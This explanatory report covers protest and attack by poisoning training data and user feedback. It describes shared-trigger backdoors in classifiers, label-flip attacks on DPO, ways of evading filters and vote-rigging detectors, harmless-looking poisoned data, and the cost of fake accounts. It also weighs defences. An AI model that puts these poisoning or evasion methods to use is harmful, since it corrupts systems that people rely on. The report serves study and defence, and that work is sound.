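| Method | Difficulty | What a small group can achieve | Main legal and ethical problems |
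|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate, because strikers get a worse service | Little | Deleting old data may require a privacy law |
| Data poisoning | High, because it takes time, coordination and sometimes expertise | Possibly a lot, until the company detects it | Deceptive and possibly illegal |
| Giving data to a competitor | Low, because people can keep using the old product | Possibly a lot, if the competitor is small | Data may reveal things about other people |

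A data strike is less demanding than a boycott. An Amazon customer could keep buying things but stop reviewing them, and a chatbot user could keep chatting but opt out of training and ignore the rating buttons. Deleting old data achieves less if the company keeps the models it has already trained on it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete its facial recognition models along with the customer photos used to train them.

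### Why a small strike does little

In 2019 Vincent and other colleagues simulated data strikes on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. *Data Leverage* draws on that work to say that recommendations nearly always lose the most accuracy for the strikers themselves, because the system knows less about their tastes. It adds that strikers can target one part of a service, for example by making recommendations worse for a single genre of film.

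A small general strike does little because each additional record improves a model less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the part of a model's error that more data can reduce is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, where $n$ is the number of training records. The exponent varies between systems.

| Share of records withdrawn | Increase in this part of the error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
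| 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% |

Losing 1 percent of its data would hardly affect the company. But if the strikers gave the same records to a small competitor that already had an equal number, the competitor's data would double and this part of its error would fall by 19 percent. A small group can therefore achieve more by giving its data to a competitor than by withholding it from a large company. This still may not put much pressure on the large company, because the competitor also needs money and has to persuade customers to switch.

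The table is based on the assumption that strikers are typical users. Organisers could have more effect by recruiting heavy users, who supply more data, or people with unusual knowledge. If most of a chatbot's Welsh speakers went on strike, the company could lose most of its feedback on Welsh but only a tiny share of its feedback overall.

Organizers might be able to recruit users for such a protest. In one survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30 percent of respondents had already stopped or changed their use of some technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so. But people who express interest may not act, and those who say they want to leave a service often find it hard.

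### Planting a shared signal

Users can gain more influence over a model by coordinating changes to their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members add a shared signal, such as an unusual symbol, to their records and attach the label they want. A classifier trained on these records learns to connect the signal with the label. Freelancers could use this to make a platform's software rate anyone with the symbol in their résumé as highly qualified.

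Technically this is a backdoor, like the trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted in language models. Hardt and colleagues still call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members are pursuing legitimate interests that happen to conflict with the company's.

They prove a lower limit on how often the method succeeds:

$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\epsilon)\Delta+\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\cdot\xi$$

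- $S(\alpha)$ is the success rate, meaning the chance that the classifier gives the target label to a randomly chosen ordinary record once someone has added the signal to it.
- $\alpha$ is the group's share of the training records.
- $\xi$ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary records that could already contain the signal.
- $\Delta$ (delta) measures how strongly ordinary data contradict the group. For records with the signal, it is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label. It is 0 if the target is already the most likely label and 1 at worst.
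- $\epsilon$ (epsilon) measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one. It is 0 for a perfect classifier, and the formula needs it to be below 0.5.

Suppose a group supplies 1 percent of the records and chooses a signal that appears in at most one ordinary record in 10,000. Assume the worst case for $\Delta$ and a perfect classifier, so $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. Then

$$S(0.01)\;\ge\;1-\frac{0.99}{0.01}\cdot 1\cdot 0.0001 = 0.9901.$$

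The group succeeds at least 99 percent of the time. In a dataset of a million records, it supplies 10,000 records with the signal, while everyone else supplies at most 99, so the group's records largely determine what the model associates with the signal.

The guarantee weakens as the signal becomes more common in ordinary records. It falls to 90 percent if the signal appears in one record in 1,000, and to 1 percent if it appears in one in 100. A less accurate classifier also weakens the guarantee. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a signal in one record in 1,000, the guarantee is about 88 percent.

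If nobody else uses the signal, $\xi$ is 0 and the formula predicts complete success for a group of any size. This can't be literally true, because a real model needs to see a pattern several times before it learns it. The formula leaves out this need for repetition because it assumes that the company knows the exact distribution of its data. The attacks in Souly and colleagues' experiments needed dozens or hundreds of poisoned records, which is a better guide to the minimum number.

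Most protesters would want to change how a model treats everyone, not just people who know a secret symbol. Hardt and colleagues also considered a group that wants a classifier to ignore something, such as the length of a video or a person's demographic background, which takes far more people. Suppose that hiding this information would change the probability of any label by at most 1 percentage point on average. With a perfect classifier, their formula guarantees a 90 percent success rate only when the group supplies about 17 percent of the records, compared with 0.1 percent for a group planting the one-in-10,000 signal.

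### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 29,783 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. The group's signal was a rarely used dash, inserted every 20 words. To measure success, the researchers put the dash into every test résumé and checked whether the model predicted the group's chosen skill.

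When the group could change both the text and the label, it consistently controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5 percent of the training set. The results came from more than 2,000 training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Freelancers can edit their résumés but may not be able to choose the labels, so Hardt and colleagues also tried adding the dash only to résumés that already had the target skill. The group then had to alter about 10 percent of those résumés, or roughly 250 for database administrator and 1,250 for software developer, a much more common skill. Even then, the model added the skill to its list of predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

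They suspected that other clues in the résumés were weakening the dash's effect. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, which made those clues less predictive, the dash controlled the top prediction much more often. More passes through the training data also helped the group, but the spacing of the dashes made little difference.

People who rate a chatbot are closer to the freelancers who can change only their text. They can all put the same phrase in their prompts, but they can't write the answers they reward. Their task is also harder, since the résumé model only had to pick from ten labels. Hillel and colleagues' models learned to prefer false statements but seldom wrote them, which shows how large the difference between picking an answer and writing one can be.

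Protesters also have to persuade people to join. Suppose membership costs each person $c$, members get a benefit equal to the success rate $S(\alpha)$, and non-members get a fraction $\gamma$ of that benefit. A self-interested person joins only if

$$S(\alpha) > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the drawbacks of joining equal 20 percent of the full benefit and non-members get 60 percent of that benefit, joining is personally worthwhile only when the group's success rate is above 50 percent. If non-members get the full benefit, joining is never personally worthwhile. Members can use a secret signal to exclude non-members from the benefit, but a protest that improves a chatbot for everyone can't exclude them, so it depends on people who care about more than their own benefit.

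### Rival groups and developers who respond

Several groups may try to influence the same system. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, simulated pairs of groups acting on recommender systems and on classifiers built from language models. In some cases, a group that succeeded alone became up to 75 percent less effective when a second group acted at the same time. Chatbot protesters would probably often weaken each other's efforts too, since some people want chatbots to refuse more requests and others want them to refuse fewer.

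*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) provides a theory of such interactions, where the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds the effect of noise, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues this work. These papers study what groups could do and do not provide evidence that any group has done so to a commercial chatbot.

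A developer can also respond by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise to each update. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers this case, and a thesis on the same question, *Algorithmic Collective Action under Differential Privacy*, finds that differential privacy makes collective action harder, by an amount that depends on the group's size and the strength of the privacy setting. People who demand better privacy may therefore get a system that is harder for them to influence.

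### The "poison AI" movement of 2026

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement, active in 2026, whose members hope to make future models less reliable by filling the internet with misleading material. Some are artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters images so that AI systems learn the wrong things from them.

The movement's best-known group is r/poisonai, a Reddit community created in January 2026. It had about 45,000 subscribers in June, according to the Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) calls it r/poison and reports 46,000 followers in August. Subscribing takes one click, so the number who post regularly must be much smaller.

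Members of r/poisonai post absurd claims and treat them as true in the replies, partly as a protest and partly as a running joke. One claimed that the US Food and Drug Administration had ruled that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. They want AI companies to collect this material and the companies' models to repeat it, which would show how poorly the models distinguish truth from nonsense.

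Poison Fountain, another project from January 2026, has a more destructive aim. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that the project is meant to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, explains that the project gives website owners links they can hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' data-collecting software to faulty code. An anonymous member told *The Register* that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

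Both projects are evidence that people want to poison AI as a protest. But they put material on the web rather than use rating buttons, so they are not evidence that anyone has done it through user feedback.

### Did the protesters change any model?

The rabies story began as a joke on r/poisonai about Vice President JD Vance. WKNA49, a website styled as a local broadcaster, then published a story that Trump had caught rabies from Vance and died on 7 June. By 25 June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist was presenting this as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the Search Assist answer cited the false WKNA49 story and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature and corrected the result.

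An AI-generated summary, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), treats this as a case of data poisoning. But DuckDuckGo explains that Search Assist looks for relevant web pages and writes its answer from them. Dellinger (2026) points out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo's AI products run on models from other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The cited story was less than three weeks old, so it is very unlikely that one of those companies had already released a new model trained on it.

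The wording of the question also made the mistake more likely. A widely shared screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he did and would mostly match pages that tell the false story. Few people would type this without having heard the joke.

A journalist's experiment also shows how quickly chatbots can pick up a false claim without being trained on it. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist, who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named its author as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Such a short delay strongly suggests that the chatbots found the page through search, rather than through training as the post's title implies.

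Poison Fountain does target training, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a model. When it launched, it was unclear how many websites would join and whether AI companies could filter out the faulty code. r/poisonai is easier to filter because a developer can exclude the whole community by name.

To show that a protest had changed a model, someone could ask the model about the false claim with its search tools turned off, then compare its answers with those of a version trained before the claim appeared. If only the newer version repeated the claim, training would be the likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a result for r/poisonai or Poison Fountain.

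### Is poisoning a legitimate form of protest?

Supporters can argue that poisoning gives the public bargaining power. Companies earn a great deal from data that ordinary people create, but one person who objects has almost no influence. Vincent and colleagues discuss proposals for "data unions" that would negotiate for the people who supply data. Poisoning could give such a union a stronger threat than a strike, because a small group can do more damage by poisoning data than by withholding it.

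But a threat gives people bargaining power only if the company knows what they want and can end the damage by agreeing to it. A union can call off a strike, but protesters who stop sending poisoned data can't remove what a model has already learned from it. Poison Fountain also has little to bargain over, since it is meant to damage AI systems, not to change how a company runs them.

Lack of consent justifies altering one's own pictures with Nightshade much better than it justifies submitting false ratings. Writers and artists whose work companies collected from the web often had no chance to refuse, and many have gone to court over it. If a company takes their work without asking, they can reasonably say that they never promised to make it useful for training. People who rate a chatbot's answers, by contrast, choose to do so.

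People who practise civil disobedience usually break a rule openly and accept the consequences. Some protesters might call poisoning civil disobedience, but a poisoner usually needs secrecy, because the company can delete any poisoned data it recognises. The members of r/poisonai are open about their aims, but most are anonymous and risk very little.

The main objection is that poisoning harms people who have done nothing wrong. Vincent and colleagues warn about poisoning systems that help disabled people, block hate speech or support medical decisions. TechRadar adds that hospitals and banks often use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer security checks, so they may be easier to poison than ChatGPT. If Poison Fountain succeeded, its bugs could end up in software that people write with AI, and they wouldn't know where the bugs came from.

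A strike also makes a product slightly worse for others, but it doesn't deceive them. A false claim about a medicine could hurt someone who believes it, and if an anonymous online group planted the claim, the victim would have no leader to hold responsible.

Critics also worry that malicious groups will copy the protesters. Companies already use similar methods for profit. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers spammed a Reddit community for "biohackers" to influence what chatbots recommend. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which as few as 13 words on a site like Reddit could often get AI agents to produce spam. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that whether people call this poisoning or a brand campaign depends on their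 perspective.

These sellers probably didn't need protesters to give them the idea. Koebler's report came out three weeks before the rabies story became news, and spammers had been manipulating Hotmail's filter more than 15 years earlier. Protesters could still make abuse easier by publishing tools that anyone can use, or by making large amounts of false content seem normal.

Protesters may also face legal trouble. Vincent and colleagues note that laws on fraud or computer abuse, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, could apply to some kinds of poisoning. Whether they apply would depend on the country and on what the protesters did, since a joke on Reddit is very different from using thousands of fake accounts to corrupt a medical system. Withholding data carries the least legal risk.

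### Withholding ratings or falsifying them

Suppose 100,000 people rate the same two answers, and 60 percent prefer the more accurate one. If 10,000 typical raters go on strike, the more accurate answer still gets 60 percent of the remaining votes, and a larger strike by typical raters wouldn't change that. If the same 10,000 people all vote for the less accurate answer instead, the more accurate one drops to 54 percent. About 16,700 typical raters would have to do this to produce a tie.

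A ratings strike would also do the company little harm, because users already leave most answers unrated and the company can score those with a reward model. Strikers would put more pressure on a company by also withholding their conversations.

Withholding ratings can backfire if the strikers aren't typical users. If people who dislike flattery are more likely to strike, the remaining ratings will favour flattery more than before. Training on those ratings may then make the chatbot more sycophantic for other users, even though the strikers submitted no false ratings.

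False ratings are more powerful, but protesters have to agree on a direction, because random ratings mostly cancel out. That coordination also makes the protest easier to detect. Vincent and colleagues note that once a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the protest becomes a data strike. The company may also delete some honest ratings by mistake, so that people outside the protest lose influence too.

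Protesters could instead coordinate honest ratings. For example, novelists who object to a chatbot imitating living writers could all give a thumbs-down whenever it does so and publicly explain why. The company could end the campaign by changing the chatbot's behaviour. But if few other people rated those answers, the novelists could have far more influence than other users, and the company would have to decide whether their view should determine what everyone gets.

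## How well does filtering remove hostile user data?

Filtering works fairly well against careless users and crude attackers, but poorly against people who push the same false claim on a subject that few honest users rate. A developer can check individual records, everything one user has submitted, or groups of similar records from different accounts.

| Level | What the developer compares | What this can catch | What it tends to miss |
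|---|---|---|---|
| Single record | A rating with the answer it concerns | Nonsense, abuse, clearly wrong ratings | Plausible ratings, especially on obscure subjects |
| User | All of one account's feedback | Accounts that are often wrong | Accounts with few ratings, or with mostly honest ones |
| Group | Similar records across accounts | Many accounts promoting one claim | Lone attackers, and groups that vary what they submit |

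### Checking one record at a time

The simplest filters discard feedback that is useless for training. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, a 2026 paper, a language model drops meaningless comments and turns the rest into explicit rules, such as using a less technical style. It then rewrites the original answer to follow those rules. A false correction could still pass this filter and become a rule if it is clearly worded.

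A stricter filter checks whether the feedback is right. Developers can ask a language model to judge this, but such judges are less reliable on problems they can't solve without the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to pick the correct repair from two that a smaller model had made, one with a complaint and one without. The judge picked correctly 87.7 percent of the time on problems it could fix by itself, but only 72.2 percent of the time on problems where it, like the smaller model, had needed the complaint. A filter like this would reject some honest corrections because the judge doesn't know enough to recognise them.

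Developers can also look for ratings that conflict with the rest of the data. They split the records into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the ratings in the part they left out. They repeat this for every part and discard the records where the prediction and the rating disagree. This method doesn't require a trusted set of correct ratings, but it works only if honest ratings outweigh false ones on a given subject.

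A filter that assumes the same error rate for every record will misjudge some of them, because disagreement isn't always a sign of error. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that people mostly agree when an answer ignores a clear instruction, but may reasonably disagree about whether a practical answer is better than a sympathetic one.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid the problem of identifying false ratings. They studied DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and an attacker who reverses some of the choices. Their method removes the pairs whose reversal would affect training most. In their simplified model, the effect of reversing pair $i$ is

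$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i, y_w) - \psi(x_i, y_l)\rVert,$$

where $\psi$ turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, the double bars measure the distance between two such lists, and $\beta$ is the constant from DPO's loss. The score is the same whichever answer the user chose, so an attacker can't change it by lying.

Suppose the attacker reverses at most $K$ of $N$ choices and the developer removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores. The remaining false choices can then shift the average training step by at most $K/(N-K)$ times the highest remaining score. With 10,000 pairs and $K = 100$, the limit is about 1 percent of that score. But the developer has to guess $K$, and loses 100 influential pairs even if nobody attacks. The guarantee also covers only models much simpler than a chatbot. A false answer that differs from the true one by a single name might have a low score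 and stay in the data.

### Checking a user's whole history

Someone who submits one false rating will often submit more, so a developer can judge a rating partly by the user's other feedback. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. They trained a small classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users, some of whom lied. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user.

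Half the users were honest and half were hostile. In the main setting, the hostile users reversed the correct label 80 percent of the time, so about 40 percent of all labels were wrong. Ju and colleagues also tested other kinds of hostile user, including some who wrote hard-to-classify messages, such as unsafe ones without swear words.

The table shows the finished classifier's error rate. Safe and unsafe test messages count equally, so guessing would give 50 percent.

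| What the hostile users did | No filter | Filter on records | Filter on records and users | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same with difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Gave mostly random labels | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
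| Sent only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The record filter used the cross-checking method described above. The combined filter first dropped every user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed individual records that disagreed. In the main setting, it cut the error rate from 31 to 12 percent, fairly close to the 8 percent that perfect removal achieved. It caught 83 percent of the hostile records but wasted a lot of data, since only 54 percent of the records it removed were hostile. When all the users were honest, it raised the error rate from 4 to 5 percent.

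Dropping whole users without checking individual records worked less well, with an error rate of 23 percent. Hostile users in the main setting labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, and this filter threw those away too. Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method that gives each record a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the cross-checking model assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other records, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a label with $f = 0.6$ scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. Removing low-scoring records brought the error rate to 15 percent.

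The filters failed on users who sent only difficult unsafe messages and marked them all safe. Five of the six methods raised the error rate from 21 percent to between 28 and 38 percent. The sixth left it at 21 percent. That method removed no data and instead blended the users' labels with the classifier's own predictions during training. Ju and colleagues suspect that the filters failed partly because the training data contained no difficult messages with correct labels. The cross-checking model therefore had no examples to teach it that these labels were false.

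The filter that dropped whole users caught 63 percent of these hostile records and removed no honest ones, yet it produced the worst classifier, with an error rate of 38 percent. Ju and colleagues don't explain this odd result, but it shows that, at least with so little data, a filter can find hostile records accurately and still fail to improve the model.

An attacker could create the same situation by rewarding false answers on a subject that nobody else rates. SafetyMix was otherwise harsher than reality, since a large product is unlikely to have as many hostile users as honest ones overall. But filtering was easier because the simulated users didn't change their behaviour to avoid the filter.

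Ju and colleagues then tried the approach on 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 user messages, and an existing classifier scored how safe each one was. Combining a message's score with the average score of the same person's other messages identified bad messages better than the message's score alone. But this test measured the quality of people's messages, not the honesty of their ratings. A user-level filter later improved the reward model for BlenderBot 3x only slightly.

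### Recent filters for votes on chatbot answers

More recent work deals with people who choose between two answers. Cai and Li argue in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that the usual way of catching careless raters, giving them test questions with known answers, doesn't suit a chatbot because users ask their own questions. They suggest showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model instead. If people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$ on average, a given user picks it with probability

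$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac12),$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful choices. With $\mu = 0.74$, a careful user picks the stronger model 74 percent of the time, and a user with $\eta = 0.2$ does so about 55 percent of the time.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who cast 50 votes each, and trained a model with DPO on the votes of the 80 percent who seemed most attentive. In one test, a reward model preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 64 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after training on everyone's votes. The same reward model was used to simulate the attentive users. The filter gave no improvement when the two answers users chose between came from the same model, because careful and random voters then look alike.

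This method targets careless users and would probably miss a patient attacker. Suppose someone votes carefully 90 percent of the time and casts the other 10 percent of their votes to promote a false claim that is equally likely to appear in either model's answer. With $\mu = 0.74$, this person picks the stronger model in about 36 of 50 votes, while an honest user does so in 37. That difference is smaller than the roughly three votes by which chance alone typically moves an honest user's total.

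Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, checks whether a user's votes fit the voting history. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's software gives each vote a number $p_i$ that tends to be small when the vote is unusual for that pair of models. It then adds up the evidence:

$$M_j = -2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i.$$

For an ordinary user, each vote adds at most about 2 to $M$ on average, so $M$ should be around 200 or less after 100 votes. If each vote had $p_i = 0.25$, $M$ would be 277, well above the site's stricter cut-off of about 243.

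The site's researchers tested this on 25 normal users and 25 who had sent repetitive or meaningless messages, such as "hi" a hundred times. The stricter setting flagged 13 of the unusual users and one normal user. The 12 unusual users it missed tended to behave strangely only some of the time. *SciArena* (2025) adopted the same check for a site that compares answers to scientific questions.

Attackers can defeat such a check by behaving normally when they have nothing to gain. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated people trying to promote one model on Chatbot Arena. A similar check caught those who voted at random when their favourite model wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking instead. The site could catch the second group by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for people who followed it, but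 this would make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

A looser filter wrongly flags fewer honest users but also catches fewer attackers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found this trade-off in a rule that suspends users after a long run of identical votes. Attackers could also avoid the rule by voting randomly when their model wasn't in the comparison.

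### Looking for groups of similar records

Group-level filtering can reveal a campaign even if every account involved looks normal. Each of 250 thumbs-ups for the same false claim may be plausible on its own, but together they could stand out. Email researchers used this idea to find hijacked accounts that were voting for the same spam.

Some of the best recent evidence for chatbots concerns retrieval, where a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. An attacker may plant several documents that support the same false claim. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a filter called CoordGuard that looks for similarities between such documents. It reduced the attack's success rate from 57.6 to 15.3 percent. Two earlier defences held the attacker's success rate to 22.8 percent when the chatbot retrieved one planted passage, but the rate rose to 59.1 percent when it retrieved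 three.

Honest people also produce similar records, especially after a major news event or the launch of a popular product. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that a filter that only examines documents as they arrive can't distinguish a coordinated attack from genuine interest in a topic. A detector that also used information about what people were searching for did much better, catching all the attacks in a test with 300 targets, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

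This probably also applies to user feedback, although neither study tested training data. A chatbot company can see which subjects its users ask about. If hundreds of accounts praise a claim about a business that almost nobody else mentions, the chatbot company has good reason to examine those ratings. But it has to do this before it removes the link between ratings and accounts.

### Most of the people a filter flags may be honest

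Even an accurate detector will flag many honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 users are hostile, and a detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. It would catch 950 hostile users and wrongly flag 4,950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile users | 950 | 50 |
| Honest users | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Only 950 of the 5,900 flagged users, or about 16 percent, are hostile. With the error rates from Chatbot Arena's test, about 12 percent would be hostile, though that test was too small to measure false alarms reliably.

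As with hijacked email accounts, leaving flagged users out of the training data does much less harm than suspending them. The developer loses 5 percent of honest users' feedback, but the hostile share of the remaining users falls from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. Suspending the flagged users would punish about five honest people for every attacker. The developer could also keep flagged users' feedback but give it less weight.

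A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, about 78 percent of the users who failed both tests would be hostile. In practice the figure would probably be lower, since an honest person with unusual opinions might fail both.

### The cost to people with minority views

A filter that treats disagreement as a warning sign will wrongly flag people with unusual views more often than other honest users. This does more harm than false alarms that fall on honest users at random. In the example above, suppose 4,000 of the 4,950 wrongly flagged users belong to a community of 5,000. The developer would lose 80 percent of that community's feedback but only 5 percent of honest feedback overall.

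*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this problem with 150 annotators, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority group. The two groups honestly disagreed on some questions. Standard methods for combining labels recovered the majority's opinion well, but got worse at recovering the minority's as the groups disagreed more often.

NUTMEG estimates a separate correct answer for each group of annotators, and measures each annotator's reliability by how often they give their own group's answer. These estimates of reliability correlated at 0.81 with annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method, MACE. However, NUTMEG requires data on which group each person belongs to. A chatbot company may not have this information, and many users wouldn't want to provide it.

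Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could infer the groups from behaviour. This may work for honest annotators, but a hundred attacker accounts that consistently promote the same false claim would look like a minority with a sincere opinion, and the filter might keep their ratings.

Filtering can also change the overall result when nobody is attacking. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the annotators who gave the most inconsistent answers. This reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new results may be better, since some of the removed answers may not have reflected real opinions, but a developer who removes inconsistent annotators is also deciding whose judgement the model will learn from.

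### Why plausible ratings are hard to reject

A filter has little to detect when an attacker only votes on answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this feedback as "protocol-compliant", since the user presses a button for its normal purpose and the model wrote the answer. The prompt may be the most suspicious part of the record, because the attacker has to get the model to produce the false answer. If the prompt looks ordinary, a reviewer has to decide whether the answer is true and, if it isn't, whether an honest person might still have liked it.

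Fact-checking helps with well-known subjects, but it takes time and may not settle a claim about an obscure company. It doesn't help with matters of taste. If an attacker wants a chatbot to recommend one brand of running shoe more often, each thumbs-up they submit could pass for a customer's honest opinion. A reviewer would have to look for signs of the attack in the number of ratings and where they came from.

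Even close inspection of the text may not catch all hostile data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to feel positive about a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it.

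Draganov and colleagues tested 11 ways of cleaning the data, including four that looked for clusters or outliers, and none reliably stopped the attack. A language model that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked flagged less than 6 percent of the poisoned records. GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining records still named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 66 percent of tests. Having another model reword every answer reduced this to 44 percent.

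This is evidence that harmless-looking records can poison a model, but it doesn't show that users could do the same with votes. The attacker supplied all the answers, and every record in the main datasets was poisoned. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned records rather than their number, so a lot of honest feedback should weaken it. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the pattern.

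## Can fake accounts be stopped or outweighed?

Developers can make fake accounts more expensive and give new accounts very little influence. Both measures help against an attacker who needs thousands of accounts quickly, but much less against one who needs only ten and takes the time to make them look trustworthy.

### What Douceur proved

In a Sybil attack, one person controls many accounts that pass for different people. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether the members of a computer network can rule this out without a trusted authority to verify identities.

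In Douceur's model, computers know each other only through messages. Each honest computer presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present several. Existing members can test newcomers by setting a task that takes all of an ordinary computer's capacity, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute.

An attacker whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest one in the network can solve 50 puzzles at once and so present 50 identities. If the network tests newcomers in turn, even a weak computer can present any number of identities by solving the puzzles one at a time.

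Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers has similar problems. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, an attacker with ten accepted identities can admit as many more as they like. If honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with one weak computer can pass under a different identity for each group of ten, which gives them 100 identities in a network with 1,000 honest members.

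Douceur concluded that a network can prevent the attack on its own only if its members have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and a newcomer needs more members to vouch for it than there are faulty or dishonest members. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

This result doesn't make fake accounts inevitable on a chatbot, because the company running it is a central authority that can decide who gets an account. But the company still has to tell people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for this, and that in practice somebody has to check people manually or in person. The company also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. One person can solve a thousand CAPTCHAs, small tasks meant to be hard for software, in a row, so they have the same weakness as puzzles set one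 at a time.

### What an identity costs

Many websites text new users a code to check that they have a phone number. Sellers receive these codes for other people, and the index behind *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks their daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo ID. It was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia.

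At these prices, verifying 1,000 accounts would cost $4,930 with Japanese numbers but $80 with Russian ones. A company that accepts numbers from every country therefore gets roughly the protection that the cheapest numbers provide. It could trust Japanese numbers more, but then honest users' influence would depend on where they live.

Stricter checks make fake accounts more expensive but don't stop people from selling them. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop advertising TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check. An attacker can also buy old accounts, or take them over as spammers did with webmail accounts.

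A proof of personhood is a credential meant to show that its holder is a distinct person, without necessarily revealing which one. The issuer might scan people's irises or meet them in person. Requiring this credential could limit each person to one account, but it can't stop people from renting their accounts out.

| Barrier | What an attacker pays | What honest users reveal | Who may be shut out |
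|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | About $0.08 to $5 per account | Phone number | People without their own number |
| Paid subscription | The subscription price for each account | Billing details | People who can't afford it or have no bank card |
| Identity document | The price of a verified account or a stolen identity | Legal name and document | People without documents, or who need to be anonymous |
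| Minimum account age | Waiting time, or the price of an old account | Almost nothing extra | Newcomers |
| Proof of personhood | Whatever a real person charges to take part | Depends on the design, and may include body measurements | People who can't reach or don't trust the issuer |

A developer could let anyone use the product but train only on ratings from people who pass these checks. This would exclude fewer people from the service than checking every user, but the model would learn mostly from those willing and able to verify themselves.

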